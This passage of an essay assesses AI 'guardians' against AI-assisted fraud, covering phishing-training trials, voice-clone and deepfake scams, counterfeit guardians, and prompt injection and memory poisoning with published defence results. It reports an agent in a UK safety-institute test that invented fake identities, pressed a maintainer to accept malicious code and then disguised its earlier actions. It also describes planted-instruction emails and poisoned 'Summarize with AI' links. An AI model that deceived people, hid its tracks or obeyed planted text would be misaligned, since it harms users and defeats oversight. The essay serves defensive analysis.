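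The labour of corresponding with potential victims used to limit this kind of fraud. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suggested in 2012 that fraudsters made their emails absurd on purpose, so that only the most gullible people would answer and they would waste less time on the rest. AI makes long conversations with doubtful people affordable, so the opening message no longer has to be absurd. In 2024 Virgin Media O2, a British phone company, used an AI "granny" called Daisy to waste fraudsters' time, keeping them talking for up to 40 minutes. This tactic would work less well against AI callers, because long calls cost the fraudsters who run them very little.

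Scams may now be easier to make unprofitable at the payment stage than at the messaging stage. An AI system can write a new message for every victim, but it cannot easily open a new bank account for each, which is presumably why the organiser asks the bookkeeper to let him use hers. Syndicates also still rely on their most skilled people to extract the money. A guardian that stopped users from lending their accounts would therefore raise a cost that AI has not reduced much. This does not apply to a government-funded propagandist or a misaligned AI seeking influence, because neither needs to profit from the people it persuades.

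### Teaching people to spot the trick

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran the largest careful trial of this training in a hospital system, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. The hospital sent ten different fake emails over eight months in 2023.

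The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of people fell for a message about an Outlook password, and about 31% for one about a change to the holiday policy. More than half of all employees clicked at least once, whether or not they had received training. The annual security course that everyone took made no detectable difference.

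Ho and colleagues also found that over half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and that people finished only 24% of sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several of the plain, non-interactive pages failed more often, perhaps because only those who kept clicking received several pages.

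Other trials mostly agree. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm, where 7% clicked on easy fakes and 15% on hard ones. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at a university. Staff who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for other staff. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people who click and suffer no consequences become bolder. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report the message largely removed this effect, while pages that pointed out the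 suspicious details in the email slightly increased it.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), by contrast, reports on a year of tests on more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, in which people who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. That figure covers only people who completed the training, and in the hospital trial that group was small and possibly unusual. In earlier studies that followed people over time without an untrained group for comparison, people may also have seemed to improve because the later fake emails were easier to spot.

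A phishing test measures whether someone clicks on one email, which is very different from a manipulative friendship lasting five weeks. But if staff learn so little even with their employer's encouragement, a guardian's design should not depend on teaching the bookkeeper to manage without it. Similarly, Rani and colleagues found that people who checked news with an AI for a month did not get better at judging news on their own. Protection that works while the user is distracted will probably help more than lessons.

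### The scam detectors already in phones and browsers

The products closest to a guardian are now reaching ordinary phones. Google's Scam Detection runs a small AI model on the phone during a call and sounds an alert and shows a warning if it detects a pattern typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urgently asking for a transfer. A similar feature checks text conversations. In 2025, Chrome began using an on-device model to recognise fake technical support pages, including ones too new to be on any blocklist. Apple's call screening, introduced in iOS 26, asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings, so the owner can decide whether to answer.

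Screening relies on what callers say about themselves, and a fraudster can lie or use a cloned voice. When Google introduced the call detector in 2024, it was off by default and did not run during calls with the user's contacts. Both choices protect privacy, and the second also avoids many false alarms. But the bookkeeper would have saved the organiser's number long before the sixth week, and the detector would then have stopped running during his calls.

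There seems to be no established independent test of these detectors comparable to the regular antivirus comparisons, and most claims about their accuracy come from the companies that make them. A fair test would include legitimate calls that resemble fraud, such as a real bank asking about a real payment. Akbulut and colleagues found with their manipulation detector that performance on obvious examples is a poor guide. The test would also have to run for weeks, with a caller who adapts, and measure whether people lost less money.

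### What carries over to a guardian

Shared reports should carry over well to guardians. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, about 5.6% of recipients reported each fake email. At that rate, about 56 of 1,000 employees would report a fraudster's message, and a single early report could be enough to get it removed from everyone's inbox. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55% of campaigns, someone reported the fake email before anyone clicked. A group of guardians could likewise warn the bookkeeper based on someone else's suspicion.

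Guardians would have to share different information from spam filters. A spam filter benefits from seeing millions of near-identical messages, and the volume of a new campaign soon makes it noticeable. An AI persuader can write a different message to each person, about gardens to one and grandchildren to another. Its phone numbers, photographs and bank accounts are harder to vary, so a report that the same account has received first payments from eleven lonely people may be more useful than any analysis of the messages. Graham wanted each user to have an individually trained filter, so that a spammer who learned to beat one would not have beaten them all. Guardians could combine these approaches by sharing evidence but judging ordinary mail separately for each user.

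As with antivirus software, a company that discovers a new fraud in the morning can update every guardian to recognise it by the afternoon, without users having to learn anything. But a mistake in an update can also reach everyone. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad update to a guardian might be harder to notice, because a guardian that had started missing certain frauds would still seem to work normally.

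The most important feature of these protections may be that they are on by default. Email providers filter spam for everyone, Windows comes with antivirus software, and the main browsers check web addresses unless the user turns the check off. Graham warned in 2002 that if email programs were badly designed, the people spammers most wanted to reach might still see the spam. An AI advisor that people have to seek out and pay for would have the same weakness, because careful people would buy it and fraudsters could concentrate on everyone else.

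The hardest part of these systems for guardians to reproduce is reliable feedback on what is malicious. Someone who receives spam recognises it at once and can report it with a button, which gives the filter another correct example. Analysts can run a suspicious file in isolation, or compare a fake login page with the real bank's. The bookkeeper can find out whether the organiser was a fraud only once the fraud is over, and if she takes her guardian's advice and sends nothing, she may never find out. With political persuasion, there may never be an answer that everyone accepts. Guardians would therefore learn mostly from the frauds they failed to stop, and only from those that victims eventually recognised and reported.

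## Fake relatives, officials and assistants

The organiser spent five weeks earning the bookkeeper's trust. A fraudster who can pass for her nephew, her bank or her guardian can skip most of that work, because she already trusts them.

Software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording. Some programs read out any text in the copied voice, while others convert the fraudster's own speech into it. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* cites an estimate that a voice clone needs 20 to 30 seconds of audio, and that a convincing fake video takes 45 minutes to make with free software. A clone copies how someone sounds or looks but not what they remember, though a fraudster can learn some of that from social media.

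### How well people and software recognise a copied voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short recordings to 304 people and, without mentioning AI, asked whether both were of the same person. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the recordings came from two people with similar voices, the typical listener mistook them for the same person 11% of the time.

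In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings were of the same person, using the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners said yes 59% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a clone, and only 69% of the time when both were real recordings of one person. People often fail to match two real recordings of the same voice, so a clone that sounds slightly wrong may not arouse much suspicion.

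In most of these trials the listeners did not know the speaker. The bookkeeper has known her nephew all his life and might do better, but there is little evidence on familiar voices, and it is not encouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and detected it in only 37% of cases.

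People detect fake voices somewhat better when they know that some are fake, but they also start to doubt real ones. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 players judged whether single voice clips were real or fake. The players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same share as in a 2021 version of the game, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. At that rate, a person would doubt more than a third of genuine calls. Commercial services, which a fraudster could easily use, produced the fakes that were hardest to detect, of which players caught 61.3%.

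Players improved slightly with practice, from 67% in their first rounds to 71% after more than 15 rounds with immediate feedback, and then levelled off. Shorter training may not help, since *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

Software detects fake speech very unevenly. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors on speech from ten recent systems. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that when it was set to make both kinds of error equally often, it missed 29% of the fakes and rejected 29% of the real recordings. Four of the eight had rates close to 50% or worse, and 50% is no better than guessing. Compressing the fakes as MP3 files raised the best detector's rate from 27% to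 48%.

Commercial detectors seem to be much better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes detectors, cites a test in which the best of eight commercial detectors was right about 89% of the time on audio that circulated in 2024. The same company's *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that its own models made three errors in 4,524 files in October 2026. The company is reporting its own first place, so that result deserves some caution, and finished recordings are easier to check than a call in progress.

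Even a perfect detector would show only whether software had produced the voice, but the bookkeeper needs to know who is calling. The detector would pass a human impostor and flag an honest friend who speaks through a synthesiser after an illness.

### Frauds with several false witnesses

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Police said everyone on the call except the victim was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Over a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, as South China Morning Post's *UK multinational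 Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports.

According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator that does not name the firm, police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video conference in advance from public video and audio of the executive. The recording contained the instructions, the fraudster ended the meeting on some pretext, and the remaining orders came by instant message. The employee never interacted with anyone on the screen, though people often describe the case as a conversation with AI doubles. Asking a question that needed an answer might therefore have exposed the fraud, as might a phone call to London during the week of payments.

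According to ITWeb's *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems*, a caller made a similar attempt at Ferrari by posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller hung up when an executive asked which book Vigna had recommended the week before.

Fraudsters who run live calls have found that they can deal with doubt better by adding a second person who backs up the story. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes a US indictment, unsealed in November 2026, that accuses three men of taking about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The alleged targets were accounting staff who could approve large transfers.

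The prosecutors allege that the scams followed a fixed sequence. An employee received a confidentiality agreement through an electronic signature service, apparently from the chief executive. A call followed in the executive's cloned voice, sometimes with video. The fake executive then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at an international firm, another impostor who usually used a real lawyer's name. This person insisted on secrecy and gave the account details. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) adds that one of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script, with lines meant to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues.

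The back office of a New York investment bank stopped one payment of about $2.85 million that an employee had authorised. Nobody had to recognise a fake voice, because a second group of people, whom the callers had not spoken to, had to release the payment.

Seniority does not seem to protect people from these scams. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* cites a Reuters report that Paolo Molesini, then chair of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message supposedly from the chief executive of the parent company, followed by a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. He had his finance department send €95 million abroad. The authorities have recovered about €53 million of it.

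Extra witnesses persuade people because, in ordinary life, witnesses are independent. If three independent witnesses are each five times as likely to confirm a genuine request as a fake one, their agreement multiplies the odds that the request is genuine by 125. If one fraudster controls all three, their agreement adds almost no evidence, because he can produce it whenever he likes. In week eight the organiser could easily put a "director of the charity" on a video call to thank the bookkeeper for the use of her account.

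### Officials, relatives and an AI agent under test

The people who impersonated American officials in 2025 seem to have wanted access more than money. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that in mid-June somebody created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor used an AI-generated voice and text to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

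The Rubio messages fitted a wider pattern, which the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates back to 2023. In the cases it describes, the impostor raises a subject the target knows well and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app. The impostor may later ask for passport copies, money, an introduction to someone the target knows, or an authentication code that gives the impostor the target's contact list. Each success gives the impostor names and details to use in the next impersonation.

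Scams that clone a grandchild's voice get more attention than the reported losses justify. According to CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* (2026), Americans reported just over $5 million of losses in 2025 from AI-assisted distress scams, which include those using cloned voices. MeriTalk's *FBI Reports Surge in Government Impersonation Scams, $798M in Losses* (2026) reports losses of $798 million to all impersonators of government officials. The $5 million figure is probably too low, like the FBI's other counts of AI-related fraud.

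All these impostors worked for people, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that invented false identities without being told to. The institute had set several models a hacking exercise, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters for hacking switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

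In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, who approve changes to the project, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

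This is the closest documented case to a misaligned persuader, but the agent was still trying to complete the task its testers had set. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to think that no permitted solution existed, and AISI cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. A few text accounts that agreed with one another were enough to put pressure on the maintainer, a stranger, without any voice cloning. He resisted because he judged the code rather than the number of people who praised it.

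### Counterfeit guardians

There seems to be no documented case of a counterfeit guardian, probably because so few people have a guardian to copy. The nearest precedent is a fraud in which criminals pose as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to people seeking its help. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes one version, in which a victim tells the fraudsters about plans to report them. Soon an "FBI agent" contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger, moves the conversation to Telegram and sends a link for updating the complaint. In another version, an AI-generated video of a senior official directs people to a copy of the centre's website, where they enter their details.

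The organiser could do the same to the bookkeeper in three ways.

He could recommend a free guardian app, perhaps in week three, and say the charity gives it to all its volunteers. A counterfeit app might work well for months, blocking real spam while quietly vouching for him. Because its good behaviour would prove little, she should check the app before she installs it. She should get it from her phone's official store, or from a web address she has found herself, and make sure the publisher is the company she meant to choose, since a name and icon are easy to copy.

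A look-alike interface takes less work. The organiser could send her to a donation page with a panel that looks like her guardian's and reads "Charity checked". A web page can draw anything inside its own window but normally cannot control the rest of the screen. She could close the page, open the guardian from its usual icon and ask whether it has checked the charity. Designers could make this easier with a button or gesture that no other program can intercept, as Windows does with Ctrl+Alt+Delete.

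He could also have someone ring her. Suppose the guardian has just asked whether she has called the charity. An hour later, a caller claiming to be from "guardian support" apologises for a fault that makes the program wrongly flag small charities, and asks her to read out a code so they can fix it. The code lets the caller into her real account. The caller might even use the guardian's voice, since anyone with a subscription could record it.

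The best check here is a rule without exceptions. For example, the FBI's complaint centre never contacts people first by phone, email or chat app, so anyone who does so in its name is an impostor. A guardian's provider could adopt the same rule, and the guardian could remind its user of it now and then. If the bookkeeper still had doubts, she could hang up, open the guardian and ask whether the provider had a support case for her.

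Someone might also impersonate her to the guardian. A caller with her cloned voice could ask the provider to remove the one-day hold on payments. Tang and Groh point out that a bank's voice check trained only to match speakers would probably accept clones of a customer's voice. A guardian should therefore never change its user's settings based on her voice alone.

### What each check proves

To call back, the user ends the conversation, finds the person's or organisation's number independently, and rings it. This proves that she has reached whoever answers that number. Caller ID proves much less, because fraudsters can make a genuine number appear on her screen. She also has to ask the right question. Instantnewsbellaire's *FBI Warns of New Phone Scam Using Real Agents' Names* explains that an FBI office may confirm that a named agent works there, which does not mean that he made the call.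 Similarly, if the organiser has borrowed a real volunteer's name, the charity will confirm that it has a Mr Ellis, so the bookkeeper should ask whether it has asked her for £400.

A code word is a simpler check. Two people agree on it face to face, and whoever receives an unexpected request asks for it. The right answer proves only that the caller knows the word. Relatives may forget it, type it into a chat that a thief later reads, or say it first to a caller who claims to be testing them. The person being asked for money should never say it. Once someone has used it on a doubtful call, the family needs a new one. A code word cannot test the organiser, because strangers have not agreed on one. People who know each other can use a shared memory instead, such as the Ferrari executive's book.

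Login keys, usually called passkeys, protect accounts with a pair of linked numbers. When a user registers with a website, her device creates the pair, keeps one number secret and gives the site the other. At each login the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret number only if the web address matches the one where she registered. A look-alike site has a different address, so the device finds no key to use there. She cannot read the key out to a caller either, because she never sees it.

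A successful passkey login proves that somebody controls her device or a synchronised copy of the key, but not that she is acting freely. A passkey would therefore not stop her from logging in to her real bank and sending the £400. Its protection is also limited by any weaker way into the account. If the site lets people recover an account with a code sent by text, the false support desk will ask for that code.

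Signed media records show where a photograph or recording came from. A camera or editing program computes a fingerprint of the file, adds notes on how it was made, and signs both with a secret key. Software can then check that the key's owner signed the file and that it has not changed since. The caption may still be false, as the organiser could send a genuine, unaltered photograph of boxes in a warehouse that has nothing to do with the charity. A missing signature is little reason for suspicion, because most genuine pictures have none.

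Personhood credentials, which are mostly still proposals, would show that an account belongs to a human. An issuer such as a government office would check each person once and give them one credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name, and the website could refuse a second account to the same holder. This would have made it harder for the agent in AISI's test to invent several supporters. A credential doesn't show that its holder is honest, since the staff of a scam compound are all real people. Some holders would also rent out their credentials or let an AI write under them. A persuader that wanted to borrow the bookkeeper's bank account might also ask for her credential.

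All the checks on accounts fail when a thief has taken over a genuine one. If her nephew gave a thief his login code, the thief's next message would come from the nephew's real account, below years of real conversation, and the guardian would see nothing wrong with the sender. She would have to reach her nephew another way, such as by phone, because a reply in the same chat would go to the thief.

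| Check | The organiser | A call in her nephew's voice | A message from her nephew's stolen account | A call from "guardian support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back | Works if she asks the charity about the request | Works if he answers | Works by phone | Works through the guardian or its official number |
| Code word | No use, since they have never agreed one | Works unless it has leaked | Works unless it is in the old messages | No use unless she and the provider agreed one |
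| Login key | Protects her accounts but not the gift | No use | Could have prevented the theft | Leaves no password to give away, but recovery codes remain |
| Signed media | May show that a photograph is unaltered | No use on an ordinary call | Little use | No use |
| Personhood credential | Shows that a person holds the account | No use on an ordinary call | Misleading, since the account really is his | No use on an ordinary call |

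The guardian could do some of this work for her. It could keep the numbers of people she knew before any trouble began, and ring the nephew while the doubtful caller was still on the line. If he also had a guardian, the two programs could confirm within seconds whether he was making the call. In several of these cases the impostor moved the conversation to another app or asked for secrecy. The guardian could watch for both, which a program can detect more reliably than a cloned voice.

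The organiser is harder to catch this way because he doesn't need to impersonate anyone the bookkeeper knows. He could even be who he claims to be, a real volunteer for the charity who also steals. Every check on his identity would then succeed, but it would still be a mistake for her to let other people's money pass through her account.

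## How a persuader could avoid or tamper with the guardian

A persuader who knows that the bookkeeper has a guardian could approach her where it has no access, or work so gradually that nothing he does stands out. He could also tamper with the guardian by planting text in something it reads. Security researchers have studied planted text closely. Claims about the other two approaches rest mostly on argument, because experiments on persuasion rarely last longer than a few conversations.

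### Channels the guardian does not see

Even a guardian that covers mail, chat, documents and phone cannot hear what a visitor tells the bookkeeper in her kitchen. The organiser could send someone to her door with a charity badge, but that would cost money and expose a person whom the police could arrest. A friend of hers who already believes in the charity would recommend it for free. Suppose the organiser has also been writing to a woman in her gardening club, who tells the bookkeeper over tea how much good the shipments do, unaware that she is passing on a fraud. Investigators use the term "affinity fraud" for schemes that spread this way through churches and clubs, often because members recommend them in good faith.

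The friend seems to be an independent witness, but everything she knows comes from the organiser. If the bookkeeper mentions the conversation, her guardian could ask how the friend first heard of the charity.

An AI agent has already tried to fake this kind of support. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, the agent that invented identities planned to post a comment from its second account a few minutes after one from its first, so that the second comment would look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification", according to Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks such attacks on his blog.

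A microphone that listened all day would close part of the gap, but it would record every visitor, with or without their consent. Relying on the one-day hold on first payments seems more practical. The hold applies however the bookkeeper came to believe the shipment was real, though it would not stop her from handing over cash.

### Influence spread over months

Suppose the organiser mentions in March that his bank was rude to him, in April that the charity's office is badly run, and in June that it is a pity her nephew rarely rings. By the time he asks for money, she has become a little less willing to consult her bank, the charity or her nephew, the people her guardian would tell her to ask. A detector that judges one message at a time would find nothing wrong, because each remark is ordinary and may well be true.

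To notice the change, the guardian would have to compare her current behaviour with an earlier record, such as whom she used to ring and how she wrote about them. A guardian that keeps learning from her recent messages would do this poorly, because its idea of what is normal for her shifts as she does. A dated copy of the record, made before the organiser first wrote, would give it a fixed comparison. But people also lose touch with relatives for reasons unrelated to fraud, so the guardian should probably ask her about the change rather than warn her about it.

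It is unclear how well such gradual influence works. The effect of a single political conversation mostly faded in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but this does not show whether the effects of small weekly pushes would add up or wear off.

A long campaign gives the guardian more chances to notice it. Suppose a campaign has six steps and the guardian has a 30% chance of noticing each one. If these chances are independent, the guardian will notice at least one step about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶), even though it misses most individual steps.

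The chances of detecting each step are probably not independent, because the same weakness could make the guardian miss all six. Suppose it detects 55% of the steps in half of all campaigns but only 5% in the other half, which use a kind of story it has never encountered. It still detects 30% of steps on average, but about 37% of campaigns go completely undetected. If it detects either every step of a campaign or none, 70% go undetected. A guardian that kept a running account of the relationship could do better than if the chances were independent, since each doubtful step would make it examine the next more closely.

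The guardian also has to decide how much suspicion justifies a warning. If it wrongly flags 5% of the steps in honest friendships as suspicious, and warns after any one flag, it will warn her about roughly 26% of her honest friends. Waiting for a second flag would cut this to about 3%, but would also reduce the share of fraudulent campaigns it catches from 88% to 58%. These figures also assume that the guardian's judgments of different steps are independent.

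### Text planted in what the guardian reads

A guardian that reads the bookkeeper's mail is exposed to prompt injection, since anyone who can write to her can also plant instructions for her guardian. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described emails that looked like ordinary messages with an attachment but contained hidden text meant to influence an AI assistant's summary (Arntz, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, 2026). One told the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. If this worked, a request the reader would have ignored in an email would reach her as a recommendation from her own assistant.

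People have also tried prompt injection in court. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a Brazilian petition with an instruction for the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, and a Connecticut claimant who used white text to hide instructions in his filings for any AI reviewer to agree with him. The Brazilian system blocked the instruction. The Connecticut claimant lost his right to file electronically, although the court said that it did not use AI to review filings.

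Other computer systems once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. Callers could control the old American telephone network by whistling certain tones into the receiver, because the switches took commands from the same line that carried voices. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls that the problem lasted until a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Similarly, a program can send a database its command separately from the customer's details, so that the database never runs anything typed into the name field.

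Nobody has yet built an equivalent for language models. A model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the email it is reading as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Labels mark where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give some labels more authority, but nothing outside the model enforces the difference. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated the similar problem in databases.

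The guardian cannot ignore every instruction in an email, because many matter to its user. If the bank asks the bookkeeper to ring the number on her card, the guardian should pass that on. It has to let her mail influence its advice without letting the sender dictate it, and no simple rule separates the two.

Planted text has also become more like ordinary persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a fake email about a company restructuring, which politely claimed that the reader's assistant had permission to retrieve an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. The email worked in half of the tests in 2025. OpenAI says that filtering out such messages amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The guardian might therefore believe the organiser's story, and might also obey instructions planted in it. Branwen's suggestion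 in *Guardian Angels* that a model tied to one owner would resist planted instructions has not been tested.

### Recommendations written into an assistant's memory

Planted text does more lasting damage if the assistant remembers it. Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, and companies have begun trying to add to those notes. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its researchers had found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts tried to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

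The prompts were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so they took effect only when the user clicked. A reader who clicked for a summary of an article could also unknowingly ask her assistant to trust the article's publisher from then on. Every case involved a real business. Several were in health or finance, and one was a security company. Free tools for making such buttons were already available.

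These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. A security specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says that criminals do not yet use the technique widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

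A false memory would suit the organiser because he is willing to wait. If a message in week two led the guardian to save a note that the charity was genuine, the guardian might rely on that note in week six and not check the charity register. Microsoft advises people to read what their assistant remembers and delete anything they do not recognise. This is sensible, but few people are likely to do it regularly, and "the charity is genuine" would not look strange to the bookkeeper, because she already believes it.

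### How well the defences worked in 2026

Developers made a lot of progress against prompt injection in 2026, but they disagree about how close they are to solving it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser assistant. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the assistant followed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the assistant against such attacks, but said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

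Anthropic reported much stronger results in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on browser assistants running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A guardian's resistance to planted text may therefore depend heavily on which model it uses.

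Anthropic also commissioned a test of its coding assistant in which all 720 attacks failed. Willison would like to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. Later in August he reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on the same assistant, which Rehberger claimed worked 80% of the time, though it relied on misleading files rather than planted instructions.

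The test most like a guardian's work was a public challenge, also described by Willison, in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded. But the assistant had an explicit rule against revealing the secret, and a guardian could not use a comparable rule to decide which charities to believe.

A persuader can also keep trying. If a guardian stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance can be very different if the attempts are not independent. Suppose exactly one of 100 possible tricks works, and the persuader does not know which. Picking one trick and repeating it 100 times gives a 1% chance of success, picking at random each time gives 63%, and trying every trick once is certain to succeed.

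Published tests show which of these comes closest in practice. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Schneier. The last column gives the result expected if attempts were independent. The tests differ, so the rows do not measure progress from one model to the next.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts | If attempts were independent |
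|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent, especially over long runs, probably because some situations resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. The 63% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic about a guardian that stops 99% of attempts, unless the persuader learns from his failures better than the attackers in these tests did. But assuming independence is too optimistic for the six-step campaign, because a guardian that misses the first step will probably miss the later ones.

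A fraudster who writes to many people needs to get past only some of their guardians. If he makes one attempt on each of 10,000 guardians and succeeds 0.2% of the time, he gets past 20 of them on average. If the guardians all use the same model, he may have no successes for months and then thousands in the week when someone finds a new trick.

### Limiting what planted text can do

Some attempts to tamper with a guardian will succeed, so it matters what the guardian can do afterwards. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the size of refunds because it expects some customers to mislead the worker. David C recommends the rule, from an online discussion, that a model handling text from an outsider should have no more power than that outsider.

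The model that reads the organiser's mail would then be unable to change the bookkeeper's settings, release a payment or record that anyone has checked the charity. It might only fill in a short form with whether the writer asks for money, how much and for whom. A program with no language model could hold every first payment for a day, regardless of what was on the form. Planted text might still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it could not release the money.

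Such limits protect money and private data better than they protect the guardian's advice. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the connections an attacker could use to extract a user's data. Willison notes that it does not stop planted text from making an answer less accurate, and the bookkeeper mainly needs accurate answers from a guardian.

Schneier's proposal would protect the information the guardian bases its advice on. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), he argues that security engineers have neglected integrity, which means keeping data accurate and free from unauthorised changes. Personal assistants need an intimate record of their users' lives, and he would keep that record in a store separate from the AI system. He says that different people are good at building AI and at protecting data, and that a separate store would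 let each group improve its part without waiting for the other.

Schneier sets six requirements for the store. It should collect data from many sources and supply them to any AI model the user chooses, and its data should be provably accurate. The user should be able to control who sees which parts and check who has seen them. The store should resist attackers who try to read or change the data, and it should be easy to use without security training. He works on such a system at the company Inrupt, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

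The main benefit for the bookkeeper would be protection against false memories. A planted message could not add "the charity is genuine" to the store without permission to write there. If a false entry got in, she could find it and correct it for every AI system that used the store. She could also let a second guardian from another company read the same record, then compare the two guardians' advice.

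The separation would not stop planted text from swaying the guardian while it read a message, because the model would still receive everything as one stream. A guardian with permission to write to the store could also be tricked into adding a false entry. To limit this, the store could label every entry with its origin, so that "the organiser says there is a shipment" never turned into "there is a shipment". A bank statement would be much easier to verify than an opinion about a friend.

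The organiser's real letters would belong in the store because they accurately record what he wrote. But he could not alter what she had written before she met him, so the store could also give her guardian the dated copy it needs to notice a gradual change.

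## What happens to people who trust the wrong advisor

A guardian misled by planted text is still working for the bookkeeper. But a guardian can also work against her because of its provider, its owner, its training or its own goals. She would then be safer without one.

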